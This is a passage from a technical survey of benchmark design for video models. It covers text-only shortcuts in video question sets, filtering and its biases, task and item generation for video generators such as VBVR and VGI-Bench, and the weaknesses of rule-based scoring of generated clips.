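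This could mean that the questions did not require order or that the model was bad at using it. Lei and colleagues therefore made a task in which models had to find videos that matched descriptions with the objects left out, such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it". The version that could use order put a correct video first 77.0% of the time, and the version without it 42.0%. The model could use order, so the older questions did not require it. The new task still had shortcuts, since the version without order scored 42.0% when a random choice would be correct less than 1% of the time.

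Cores and colleagues similarly compared MVBench with TVBench in 2024. The table shows the accuracy of Tarsier-34B, one of the strongest open video models at the time.

| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| No video | 35.7% | 34.4% |
| One frame | 45.1% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 61.2% | 38.0% |
| Reversed frames | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| Frames in order | 67.6% | 55.5% |

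Playing the clips backwards made no difference to the score on MVBench but pushed it below chance on TVBench, which is good evidence that the model was following events. Accuracy on questions about the direction an object moves fell from 48.3% to 4.3%, because an object in a reversed clip appears to move the other way.

The best models have since become much better at TVBench. In a November 2026 update, Cores and colleagues report scores of 87.35% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 86.71% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 79.09% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the best open model they tested. The tests showing that TVBench has no text or single-frame shortcuts used models from 2024 and need to be repeated with these stronger ones.

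The builders of Video-MME, another widely used set, removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but newer models score well above chance without it. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave newer models only the questions and answer options. On Video-MME, where chance is 25%, GPT-4o scored 47.0%, GPT-5 48.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. On VideoMMMU, a set of expert-level questions where chance is 9.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.1%.

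They describe four kinds of question that models can answer from text:

- The wording gives a hint. A question asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and one option says that it becomes more colourful.
- General knowledge is enough, as when a question asks what a person descending a cliff relies on for support, and the answer is a rope.
- The wrong options are implausible. Someone pouring cooking oil is more likely to pour it into a wok than onto the floor.
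- The model imagines a typical scene that happens to match the clip. Asked what a cat is doing, it answers that the cat is grooming itself.

In the cat example, the text doesn't reveal the answer, and the model guesses a likely one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions in popular sets from text alone, but this counts lucky guesses as answerable. After correcting for random guessing, the figure for Video-MME is about 31% for GPT-5 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brown and colleagues found that training Qwen2-7B on the test questions raised its text-only score on Video-MME by only 4.1 points. This means that models can answer these questions without the video mainly because of general knowledge and wording, not skewed answers.

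The audit by Song and colleagues is the broadest evidence on whether benchmark questions need the video. They tested a series of "attackers" on up to 300 questions from each benchmark, giving each attacker access to more than the last. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where an attacker scores within five points of what Gemini 3.5 Flash scores with the full video.

| What the attacker sees | Benchmarks that break at this level |
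|---|---|
| Options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions in the set and their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the clip | 15 |
| None of these is enough | 38 |

Some benchmarks break on options alone because they are so hard that the full-video score is itself close to chance, which is a different fault from leaking answers. A benchmark that breaks on captions may still require the events in the clip, though not the fine visual detail, because captions carry much of a video's content. The score from one frame alone came within five points of the full-video score on only 8 of the 78 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran all the tests at this level.

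On the 51 benchmarks that reached the last level and had complete results, models typically kept 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. On six of the 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning, they kept more than 90%.

DementiaCare-Bench is an extreme case of a benchmark that models can do well on without the video. Sheikholeslami and colleagues tested twelve models with no frames and with 8 to 128 frames. Six of them scored strictly highest with no frames, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.7% both without frames and at its best frame count. Gemma 3 27B scored 84.8% without frames and 85.1% with them. The two models that gained most from the video, by 12.5 and 6.7 points, were the two that scored lowest without it.

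Three of the six differences in favour of no frames are under one point, which is too small to mean much with 2,023 questions. The set is also narrow. Its 94 clips come from 56 videos in which actors play the people with dementia, and three sources supplied most of the material. Much of what these videos teach caregivers is general advice that a language model can already give. Qwen3-VL-32B answered every clinical safety question correctly without seeing a frame. The set shows how badly a question set can fail its builders' intentions, but it is little evidence of how common such failures are.

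### Removing the questions that leak

The obvious fix is to delete questions that a model can answer without the video. In 2019, Jasani and colleagues did this for MovieQA by splitting its questions into a "biased" part, which their program could answer, and an "unbiased" part, which it could not. After training on each part separately, the program scored 99.4% on the first and 25.7% on the second. A drop was expected because the same program had made the split, so a different text-only model is a fairer test. That model scored 32.5% on the full set and 22.5% on the unbiased part, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

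A filter does not always work this well for other models. Sheikholeslami and colleagues labelled questions as requiring ordered frames when GPT-4o could answer them only with ordered frames. On a held-out part of the set, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 55.3% of those questions without frames. A filtered set also disadvantages the model used to filter it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their own filter is more general. They used GPT-5-mini to remove text-answerable questions from a large training set, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could not answer 85% of the remaining questions from text either. Lucky guesses could account for much of the other 15%, but Qwen is the weaker model, and a stronger one might well have answered more of the questions from text. The filter also improved training, which is better evidence. A model trained on the 181,710 remaining questions averaged 59.5%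 over three benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for one trained on all 263,071, when both received 64 frames.

The same bias complicates Video-Index, which Song and colleagues built after their audit. They started with the questions from 112 benchmarks and removed those that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text, the options or one frame. They also removed questions that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B could answer from 32 frames in order, which excludes good questions that happen to be easy. From the rest, they chose 840 of the hardest. Claude Opus 5 outscored every open model on these by more than 37 points. Some of that difference may come from the selection, since the open models may share weaknesses with the Qwen models used for filtering.

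Deleting questions also changes what a set tests. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, targeting questions with predictable answers. The rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the new and old sets are not comparable. For a model trained on similar questions, seeing the video added 12.4 points before the deletions and 16.7 after, while deleting the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4 on average. The gain barely changed for models that had learned fewer of the patterns.

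### Testing whether a model uses the video

If a model answers a question correctly without the video, the question is weak, but the model may still use the video when it has one. Cores and colleagues found that Tarsier-34B's correct answers with text and with video agreed in 85.3% of cases on MVBench, and took this as a sign that it relied on text. But a model that used the video well would also get the questions that can be answered from text right, and would show the same agreement.

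DementiaCare-Bench shows that an overall score can hide a model's use of video. On the held-out part of the set, giving Qwen3-VL-32B the frames lowered its score by 3.3 points. GPT-4o could answer most of these questions from text, and on those the frames lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 9.9 points. The frames raised its score by 17.4 points on questions that required them in order, and by 53.2 points on questions that needed some visual evidence but not the order.

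The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that the gain from video often stays flat or shrinks as models improve. A model that answers 58% of the questions from text alone can gain at most 42 points from watching the video, while one that answers 25% can gain up to 75. So a shrinking gain can mean that fewer questions are left to test vision.

Minimal pairs are a more direct test. Each pair is two nearly identical clips that, like the paired photographs in VQA, share a question but have different correct answers. In the cups example, both clips could start with the ball under the left cup and end on the same picture, and differ only in one swap in the middle.

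The best-known set of this kind is Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which has 55,000 questions about physical events in real and simulated videos. Its main score counts a pair only if the model gets both clips right (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). With two possible answers, a model that answers from the question alone gives both clips the same answer, so it gets half the clips right but no pairs. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports 40.2% for the best model then available and 92.9% for people. Newer models may do much better.

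Pairs of near-identical clips are hard to find in real footage, and pairs made by simulation or editing may contain traces that distinguish one clip from the other. If the clips differ in one visible object, a single frame is still enough to answer the question, so the builder has to run the single-frame and shuffled-frame tests on pairs too. A low score also doesn't always mean poor reasoning, because a model that samples one frame a second may miss the brief event that separates the two clips.

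Some sets instead ask the model to point to its evidence. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,560 clips in which a model has to say what happened, when, and where in the frame. It tests models on the original clips and on shuffled, ablated and masked versions. A model may guess from the wording of a question that a clip shows someone pouring a drink, but it is much less likely to guess the right seconds and part of the frame. The method works only for questions about an event with a definite time and place, and someone has to mark both for every clip.

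## Choosing and generating tasks for models that make videos

Researchers choosing tasks for video generation models have to check whether solving each task requires a valid sequence of states or only one picture of the answer. If one picture is enough, an image model can compete, and a good score is little evidence that a model reasons through frames. Similarly, a question about a clip is only useful if the model needs the clip to answer it.

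### Tasks that need a sequence of states

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes only tasks that are decomposable or dynamic. A decomposable task, such as solving a maze, takes several logical steps, and the frames in between show milestones on the way to the solution. In a dynamic task, the change itself is the answer, as when the video has to show what happens after two objects collide. Marking out the objects in a photograph is neither, because one edited picture contains the whole answer.

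They also split each task into an explicit target, such as "solve the maze", and implicit constraints, such as not crossing the walls. A valid video has to reach the target without breaking a constraint in any frame.

Some of VIPER's own 16 tasks meet this definition only loosely. One asks for a single chess move that gives checkmate, and a picture of the final board would show the answer. Another is Sudoku, where the order in which the digits appear doesn't affect the answer. For VGI-Bench, He and colleagues similarly require that success depend on the intermediate states, and they leave out tasks that only ask a model to recognise or locate something.

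VBVR is more permissive. "Video dependency" is one of its criteria for accepting a task, but its designers deliberately kept tasks that test static recognition, as *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* explains. The benchmark's 150 tasks include circling the largest number, identifying a Chinese character and marking right-angled triangles.

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate how many such tasks there are. This successor to VBVR has 300 tasks and comes in a video version and a picture version, so Xu, Wang and colleagues had to decide how many pictures a complete answer to each task needs. For 209 tasks, a picture of the final state is enough. Another 58 need selected states, such as one board per move in a sliding-block puzzle, and 33 need evenly spaced snapshots of a continuous motion, such as a rotation. Mazes are among the 58, but a single picture is enough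 for them if it has the route drawn on it.

Breadth is a reasonable goal for VBVR and VBVR-Pro, which also supply training data, but it means their overall scores mix tasks that need a video with a larger number of tasks that do not.

### Mazes in text, pictures and video

Maze results in the Veo 3 study depended heavily on the kind of model and the form of the maze. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. The improvement is large, but this measure, called pass@10, gives little information about how often a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 78% is consistent with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 14%, if all the mazes are equally hard, to 78%, if the model always solves some mazes and never solves the rest.

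Nano Banana, Google's image model, which draws the route on the picture of the maze, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, with characters standing for walls and corridors, but did worse than Veo 3 on 9×9 mazes. It generally struggled when it received a picture instead.

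Wiedemer and colleagues think these comparisons suggest that solving a visual problem step by step in a visual medium has advantages. The results on irregular mazes and on the 9×9 mazes in the comparison with Gemini support this. The results on rectangular mazes do not, because an image model matched Veo 3 on them without showing any steps. The text version also changes the task, since it tells the model where every wall is, so the model doesn't have to see them. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may compare differently.

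Success rates on mazes also vary widely between test sets. Xu and colleagues report that Veo 3.1 solved none of the square, hexagonal or circular mazes in VideoThinkBench, another benchmark for generators. The two tests use different mazes and grading, so the results do not show that Veo became worse. A claim that a model can solve mazes means little unless it gives the size and style of the maze, the number of attempts and the grading rules.

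VBVR-Pro allows a broader comparison because image and video models attempt the same 100 test tasks. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for four commercial models. For the two groups of tasks, it gives separate scores for each half of the benchmark.

| Model | Output | All tasks | Perception tasks | Transformation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Pictures | 0.564 | 0.682 and 0.739 | 0.246 and 0.243 |
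| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Pictures | 0.557 | 0.679 and 0.744 | 0.307 and 0.223 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Video | 0.499 | 0.471 and 0.538 | 0.435 and 0.588 |
| Kling 3.0 | Video | 0.392 | 0.426 and 0.421 | 0.323 and 0.455 |

The image models score higher overall because they do much better on perception tasks, such as counting or comparing shapes. The video models score higher on transformation tasks, which involve moving, rotating or rearranging objects. This fits the idea that video helps when the answer depends on how something changes.

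The comparison is not quite even because the prompt for the picture version states how many pictures to produce and what each should show. In a sliding-block puzzle with one picture per move, the number of pictures is the length of the solution, which the video prompt does not include.

A benchmark builder can use an image model as a baseline, much as a text-only model serves as a baseline for questions about clips. He and colleagues converted 16 of VGI-Bench's 27 tasks so that a single picture could show the answer. Nano Banana Pro solved 55.0% of the converted items, while the best video model, Seedance 2.0, completed 14.0% of the video items without breaking a rule. The gap suggests that showing a whole process correctly is much harder than showing its result, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks and the videos have to pass many more checks.

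### What an item contains

Each VIPER item has a list of process constraints in addition to the usual image, prompt and reference. The prompt describes the image, states the goal and fixes the style of the video, for example by asking for a static camera. The reference is a video of the correct solution if a program drew the item. Otherwise, it may be an image of the solved state or a written solution.

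For the 9×9 maze, the constraints would be that the dot may not cross a wall or jump, and the reference would be a video of a correct route.

Benchmarks differ in whether the prompt states the constraints. Li and colleagues describe constraints as rules that the prompt does not state directly but that anyone solving the task would have to follow. The maze prompt in VGI-Bench, by contrast, explicitly forbids the toy car to climb, jump, fly over or clip through any wall. Leaving a rule unstated tests whether the model understands what a maze is, but it makes a failure harder to interpret, because the model may have treated the walls as decoration. Stating the rules removes that explanation, but the item then tests instruction-following as well as planning.

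A VBVR item has a first frame, a prompt, a final frame and a solution video. The constraints are part of the program that scores the task, so the item doesn't list them separately.

### Three ways to make items

Researchers make items by hand, with a program, or with an image model whose pictures someone then checks. The table compares several benchmarks. The figures for the first four come from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*.

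| Benchmark | Main method | Tasks | Test items | What one more item takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-CoF | By hand | 12 | 120 | A person's time to find or make a picture and write the prompt |
| Gen-ViRe | By hand | 24 | 72 | The same |
| V-ReasonBench | Programs | 13 | 326 | Little, once the program exists |
| VR-Bench | Programs | 5 | 1,538 | Little, once the program exists |
| VBVR | Programs | 150 | 7,500, of which the benchmark uses 500 | About a tenth of a cent |
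| VBVR-Pro | Programs | 300 | 500, from 100 of the tasks | Little, once the program exists |
| VIPER | A mixture of all three | 16 | 309 | Depends on the task |
| VGI-Bench | Image models and human checks | 27 | 810 | One or more generated pictures and a person's time to check them |

Making items by hand gives the most freedom, because a person can use any photograph and ask for anything a video could show, but the sets stay small. Gen-ViRe has three items per task, so if each item is marked right or wrong, a model can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on a task. VR-Bench has about 300 items per task, enough to detect modest differences between models, but all of them are maze-like puzzles. A hand-made set is also hard to renew once its items are public and may have entered the training data.

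Programs make it easy to replace a benchmark's items and, as in CLEVR, supply the right answer with each one. Most of the work goes into designing each task and writing its program. VBVR needed more than 50 researchers and engineers to design and write its generators, which could then produce a million items in two to four hours on rented servers for $800 to $1,200. But a mistake in a program affects every item it makes, and those items tend to look alike.

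Image models can make puzzles generated by a program look realistic. To make a maze for VGI-Bench, He and colleagues begin with a line drawing in which a blue circle marks the start and a pink-red square marks the goal. They instruct an image model, such as GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana Pro, to turn the drawing into an indoor photograph seen from above. Lines become low wooden walls, the floor becomes carpet, the circle becomes a small robot car and the square becomes a red mat. They also tell the model to keep the position and length of every wall.

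Image models do not always follow such instructions. A misplaced wall can block the only route or open a shortcut, making the reference answer wrong. He and colleagues therefore inspect every picture and regenerate or edit it until it matches the design. Each item takes much more work to make than one from VBVR, but they accept this because they think plain drawings put video models at a disadvantage unrelated to reasoning.

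When items are used for testing rather than training, the cost of making each one matters less than the cost of running a model on it. He et al. list a price of $0.20 per second for Veo 3.1, so an eight-second clip costs $1.60. One attempt at all 810 items would cost about $1,300, and ten attempts about $13,000. At the same price, one attempt at each of a million generated mazes would cost $1.6 million.

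He and colleagues saved money by testing each model on half of the items. To check this, they ran five models on all the items of six tasks. Scores were between 0.3 and 3.7 points lower on the half set than on the full set. The two weakest models, Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, swapped places, although the paper reports that the ranking stayed the same. They scored 14.3 and 14.7 on the full set, so the swap hardly matters, but differences of a few points on the half set are too small to rank models by.

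### How VBVR would make the maze

VBVR's pipeline starts with proposals from many contributors. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* reports that 150 of more than 500 designs passed, but its appendix lists 200 kept from more than 300 candidates. The 200 may count some tasks twice, since the suite has 100 training tasks and 100 test tasks, with 50 in both groups.

Five designers reviewed each other's proposals, usually over two or three rounds, and a design needed the approval of at least three of them. They applied six criteria, which the 9×9 maze meets as follows:

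| Criterion | What it requires | The 9×9 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Information sufficiency | The first frame shows everything the solver needs | The walls, the red dot and the green dot are all visible |
| Deterministic solvability | The task has one correct solution, or the rules define which solutions count | The maze has only one route, or the prompt asks for the shortest |
| Video dependency | The task suits a video | The dot has to travel along the route |
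| Visual clarity | The solver can tell objects apart and read any text | The dots fit inside the corridors and stand out from the walls |
| Parametric diversity | The program can make at least 10,000 distinct, non-trivial items | The number of possible layouts is enormous |
| Technical feasibility | The software can draw every item without errors | The picture contains only lines, squares and circles |

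If every cell of the grid is part of a corridor and exactly one route connects any two cells, a 5×5 grid has about 558 million possible mazes, and a 9×9 grid has about 8 × 10^33.

Under these criteria, the designers rejected collisions with friction because tiny changes in the starting conditions lead to very different paths, which makes a single solution video a poor standard. They also rejected predicting how a person will move, because many continuations are equally valid, and circuits of logic gates, because the chain of steps is too long and cluttered for a short clip.

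They also dropped Sudoku, which they considered too difficult and better suited to still pictures. Xu and colleagues later included it in VBVR-Pro, and VIPER includes it too, so benchmark designers disagree about what counts as a video task.

Once a design passes, a programmer writes a generator for it. For the maze, the generator would work in these steps:

1. It receives a random seed, a number that determines all its random choices. The same seed always produces the same maze.
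2. It chooses a grid size, a start, a goal and colours within fixed ranges. VBVR's grid tasks typically range from 5×5 to 10×10.
3. It places the walls and searches for a route. One common method marks the cells one move from the start, then those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This finds the shortest route. If there is no route, the generator makes a new maze.
4. It checks the layout for objects that overlap too much or run off the edge.
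5. It draws the first frame, 512 pixels wide and high, with the dot at the start, and writes the prompt.
6. It draws the final frame, with the dot at the goal, and makes a video of the dot following the stored route at 24 frames a second.

The model under test receives only the first frame and the prompt. The final frame and the solution video are for training and grading.

Some commercial models accept only certain picture shapes. Sora 2, for instance, produced only wide or tall videos, so the VBVR team had to add a plain border to square pictures and remove it before grading. In VGI-Bench, He and colleagues avoid this by making every picture in the wide 16:9 format.

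### Keeping training and test items apart

VBVR has 150 tasks. It generates 50 test items for each task and 10,000 training items for each of 100 of them, using separate ranges of seeds for training and test items. For example, a training maze might come from seed 41,207, while the test mazes all use seeds above a million.

Different seeds do not guarantee different items. Two 9×9 mazes will almost never be identical, but other tasks have fewer possible items. The VBVR team estimates that its generator for Raven's matrices, a type of pattern puzzle from intelligence tests, can make more than 100,000 distinct items. If it could make exactly 100,000, each equally likely, a new item would match one of 10,000 training items about one time in ten. So the program also has to compare the items themselves.

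To avoid exact duplicates, VBVR's generators record the settings they have used. Xu and colleagues store more for VBVR-Pro, saving the seed, the full problem description and the complete solution with every item. They use these records to remove duplicates and separate the training and test sets.

Even if the training and test mazes are perfectly separated, they look alike. A model trained on 10,000 mazes from one generator learns the generator's colours, its line widths and the way its dot moves. Both suites therefore also test models on 50 tasks for which they provide no training items. This tests transfer between tasks, though programs drew all the tasks in the same style.

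VBVR-Pro also tries to make the tasks less alike. Xu and colleagues revised VBVR's 150 tasks and added 150 new ones, with more varied scenes and several wordings of each prompt. The typical new task has 80 separate areas of colour in its first frame, compared with 12 for the typical revised task. In 113 of 150 blind comparisons between a new task and an older one, the new task appeared to need deeper reasoning.

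The same analysis found that only 7% of the revised VBVR tasks need several steps of reasoning, compared with 47% of the new ones. Most of the older tasks require applying a single rule to the picture. A high VBVR score therefore mainly shows that a model can follow an instruction and make a controlled change to a scene.

### Sorting tasks by ability

Most benchmarks sort their tasks into groups and report a score for each, so readers can see where a model is weak. VBVR has five groups, based on ideas from psychology: perception (45 tasks), abstraction (33), transformation (29), knowledge (23) and spatiality (20). VIPER has six: temporal, structural, symbolic, spatial, physics and planning. VGI-Bench has four task types, and He and colleagues also label each task with one to three of seven skills, such as planning or physics.

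Benchmarks can put the same task in different categories. VBVR lists mazes under spatiality. VIPER puts them under structural reasoning, with chess, tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, while its spatial group consists of rolling dice, rotating cubes and reassembling a cut-up picture. A model can therefore get a low spatial score on one benchmark and a high one on another without behaving inconsistently.

The groups are also less systematic than they appear. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* explains that its designers started with loose categories, invented tasks they found worthwhile and then sorted them. This produced more varied tasks than filling fixed categories would have. But a group's score is an average over whatever tasks the designers thought of, and the same model could score differently on another set. Xu and colleagues let a task have several labels, which at least acknowledges that a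 maze requires both seeing the walls and planning a route.

### Keeping tasks that some models can solve

VBVR's designers judged proposals by discussion. He et al. also tested theirs on video models. For each proposed task, they ran two items from the easiest of its three levels on several leading models, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They accepted the task only if at least one model solved a sample and at least one failed, and otherwise revised the design and the pictures.

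The main reason He and colleagues filter out impossible tasks is that if every model fails because the solution does not fit into the clip, or because the task requires medical knowledge, the result does not show how the models differ. Tasks that every model solves are equally unhelpful. Tasks near the limit of what current models can do separate strong models from weak ones, and He and colleagues expect them to remain challenging for future models. They describe the filter as a basic check that a video can express the task, not as proof that the task is fully solvable.

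As with filtered sets of questions about clips, the scores depend on which models did the filtering. Suppose, as an invented example, that builders start with 100 candidate tasks, drop the rejected ones instead of revising them, and then compare a typical filtering model with a new model that took no part in the filtering.

| Candidate tasks | Number | Solved by a typical filtering model | Solved by the new model |
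|---|---|---|---|
| All filtering models solve them | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Some solve them and some fail | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| No filtering model solves them | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| All candidates | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Tasks that pass the filter | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) |

The new model is better on the full set, but the two models are equal on the filtered set. The filter removed the 30 hard tasks on which only the new model had any success, and the 30 easy tasks on which it was slightly worse. With other numbers, the filter could favour the new model.

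Chance also affects which tasks pass, because a video model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose each model solves a task one time in ten. If the builders try three models once each, at least one succeeds 27% of the time, and with six models, at least one succeeds 47% of the time. Testing more models therefore lets more hard tasks through, and a builder who keeps revising a task and trying again will eventually get a lucky success.

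The effect on VGI-Bench is probably milder than in the example, because He and colleagues tested only the easiest level and revised tasks instead of just discarding them. They name only three of the filtering models, so readers can't tell which models in their results took part. Still, Seedance 2.0 scored 51.0 on tasks that were neither trivial nor impossible for several models from early to mid-2026. The score doesn't measure the share of visual problems in general that the model can handle. A benchmark built the same way with models from late 2026 would contain harder tasks, and Seedance 2.0 would probably score lower on it.

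A filter based on people, like the one for ARC-AGI-2, avoids most of this because its standard stays the same as models improve. He and colleagues tested people only after building the benchmark. The participants, students with a background in computer science, solved 97.1% of the items they tried. They drew their answers on the picture or described them aloud, so the result shows that the puzzles are clear and solvable, but not that a short video can express every solution.

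The designers set the three difficulty levels by their own judgement. Most models score lower as the levels rise, but Wan 2.7 scored higher on the medium tasks about changes over time (42.6) than on the easy ones (38.9). He and colleagues attribute such reversals to the instability of current models and advise treating the levels only as a general trend.

### What fits into a clip

Clip length limits all of these benchmarks. In the VGI-Bench tests, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 produced eight-second clips, and the other models produced clips of five or ten seconds. He and colleagues require every solution to fit within about five to ten seconds, and state that longer tasks, such as assembling furniture over several minutes or planning a long journey, are outside the scope of their benchmark.

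Clip length limits how long a maze's route can be. An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second has 192 frames. If the route through a 9×9 maze takes 40 moves, the dot has about five frames for each move. The longest possible route visits all 81 cells in 80 moves, which leaves about 2.4 frames for each. At that speed, even a correct video is hard to follow, and a grader that looks at only a few frames a second will miss most of the route.

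Other puzzles reach the limit sooner. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of VGI-Bench's tasks, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least seven moves with three discs, 15 with four and 31 with five. With five discs, an eight-second video has about a quarter of a second for each move. A builder who wants to compare generators with language models on planning therefore has to use small stacks.

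Builders can make short tasks harder by, for instance, adding distracting objects, extra rules or wrong choices that look right at first. These changes test attention and rule-following more than the ability to plan far ahead. Clip length can also affect comparisons between models. If a solution takes nine seconds at a natural pace, a model that produces ten-second clips has enough time to show it, but a model limited to eight seconds must show it faster than that.

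## Scoring a generated video by fixed rules

A rule-based scorer is a program that measures something in a generated video, such as the position of a dot or the colours in a grid, and compares it with a known answer. It gives a video the same score every time and costs very little to run. But someone has to write rules for every task, and the score reflects only what those rules check.

### Reading an answer out of pixels

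A program receives each frame as a grid of pixel colours. The scorer has to extract the information the task depends on from these colours, such as a filled cell, a number of animals or a route through a maze.

The most direct method compares the frame with a picture of the correct answer. Weighting all pixels equally works badly because most of them belong to the background, so a slight change of shade everywhere can outweigh a wrong symbol in one corner. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses masks to mark the part of the picture that matters, and gives differences there more weight than differences elsewhere. A threshold then decides whether the video passes. When the task is to complete a sequence of symbols, for example, more than 90% of the pixels in the missing part must be right.

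The threshold has to suit the drawing. If the missing symbol is a small dot that covers a twentieth of its cell, an empty cell has about 95% of its pixels right and would pass. The six models in the study passed at most 15% of these items with five attempts at each, so empty cells cannot have passed often.

For pictures made of cells, the program can grade each cell separately. In one Veo 3 task, the model has to complete the right half of a 10×16 grid as a mirror image of the left half. Wiedemer and colleagues average the colour inside each cell, which smooths out blurred edges, and measure how far it is from the correct colour on a scale designed to match human colour perception. A cell more than 15 units away counts as wrong, and the video passes only if no cell is wrong. With one wording of the prompt, Veo 3 completed 68% of the random patterns perfectly and got seven cells wrong on average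 over all attempts. The failed attempts therefore averaged about 22 wrong cells, so the model tended to get a pattern either entirely right or badly wrong.

A program can count objects by finding connected components, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that all pass some test. For the task in which Veo lines up animals against a white background, the scorer converts the last frame to greyscale, separates dark pixels from light ones and counts the dark patches. It doesn't check that the patches are animals. It would count two animals whose tails touch as one, and it might count a dog with a white band around its middle as two.

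Tracking follows an object from frame to frame. For the 9×9 maze, a tracker could work like this:

1. In each frame, find the red pixels and take the centre of the patch as the dot's position.
2. Look up whether that position is in a corridor or a wall.
3. Compare it with the previous position, and treat a large distance as a jump.
4. Check that the green goal has not moved.
5. Check that the dot reaches the goal.

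The Veo 3 maze checker applies the same kinds of tests. A correct solution can score zero for reasons unrelated to the route. For example, the tracking program may lose the dot if it turns orange halfway through.

Benchmarks often combine these methods. *TiViBench* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tracks the moving object in tasks where the route matters, such as mazes, and checks only the final state in others. It uses ordinary image-processing software to compare a finished Sudoku with the solution, whereas V-ReasonBench has a VLM read the digits. Xu and colleagues avoid comparing raw pixels where they can. Their programs find the relevant objects and extract their colour, shape, position or number, so a correct answer does not lose marks for being a few pixels off.

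### The last frame or the best frame

A program that grades a single frame needs a rule for choosing it. V-ReasonBench always uses the last frame. This fixes in advance where the answer should be, but it relies on the picture staying still once the task is done. Most generators produce clips of a fixed length and often keep animating to the end. Li and colleagues call this stop failure. A chess move that gives checkmate takes a second or two, and the model may keep changing the board until the clip ends. In a maze video, the dot might reach the goal after five seconds and then drift away, and a last-frame rule would mark the video as a failure.

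Longer clips leave more time for this. Luo and colleagues compared shorter and longer Sora 2 clips of the same puzzles, such as four seconds against eight. The longer clips were not consistently better, and unrelated objects appeared in the final frame of some. Their evidence is a set of examples, so it does not show how often this happens.

The alternative is best-frame scoring, which grades every frame and keeps the highest score. Wiedemer and colleagues report both where they can. They treat the best-frame score as a ceiling on performance, since nobody knows in advance which frame will be best. Finding that frame requires the correct answer, which a person using the model to solve a new problem does not have.

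Best-frame scoring can also pass a video by accident, because each of the 192 frames in an eight-second clip is another chance to match the answer. If the animals in the animal task walk in one at a time until there are nine, every count from one to nine appears in some frame, and a best-frame rule would pass the video whichever of those counts was correct. Wiedemer and colleagues score that task on the last frame.

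Wiedemer and colleagues suggest asking in the prompt for a glowing red dot to appear once the goal is reached, so that the program can identify which frame to grade. They also suggest giving the model something harmless to keep moving, such as a spinning ball. The model might not follow either instruction.

### Partial credit for the wrong door

VBVR-Bench, the test set of the VBVR suite, has a separate scoring rule for each of its 100 tasks. Each rule adds up several weighted parts to give a score between 0 and 1. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* documents the *Key Door Matching* task most fully. The first frame shows a maze with a green dot, several coloured keys and several coloured doors. A typical prompt asks the model to fetch the blue key and take it to the blue door.

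| Part | Weight | How the program scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 30% | Full marks if the dot gets more than 150 pixels from its start, less for shorter distances |
| Key | 35% | Full marks if the dot comes within 50 pixels of a key and that key is gone at the end; 60% of the marks if the key stays |
| Door | 25% | Full marks within 40 pixels of a door, less up to 100 pixels, and nothing if the door's colour differs from the key's |
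| Order | 10% | Full marks if the dot visits the key before the door, a fifth of the marks if it visits the door first |

If the dot never gets 30 pixels from its starting point, the whole video scores zero. Readers can work out the scores of other videos from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix.

| What the video shows | Movement | Key | Door | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dot takes the blue key to the blue door | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
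| The dot takes the blue key to the red door | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| The dot wanders far but touches no key | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The dot stays at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The dot takes the red key to the red door | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The dot goes through walls to the blue key and the blue door | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A video in which the right door never opens can therefore get three quarters of the marks. Under the paper's guidelines, human graders should give such a video 2 or 3 points out of 5.

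The errors in the last two rows are more serious, because the video breaks the instructions and still gets full marks. The printed rule checks that the key and door match each other, but not that they match the colour named in the prompt. It also has no test for walls. The released program may contain checks that the pseudocode leaves out.

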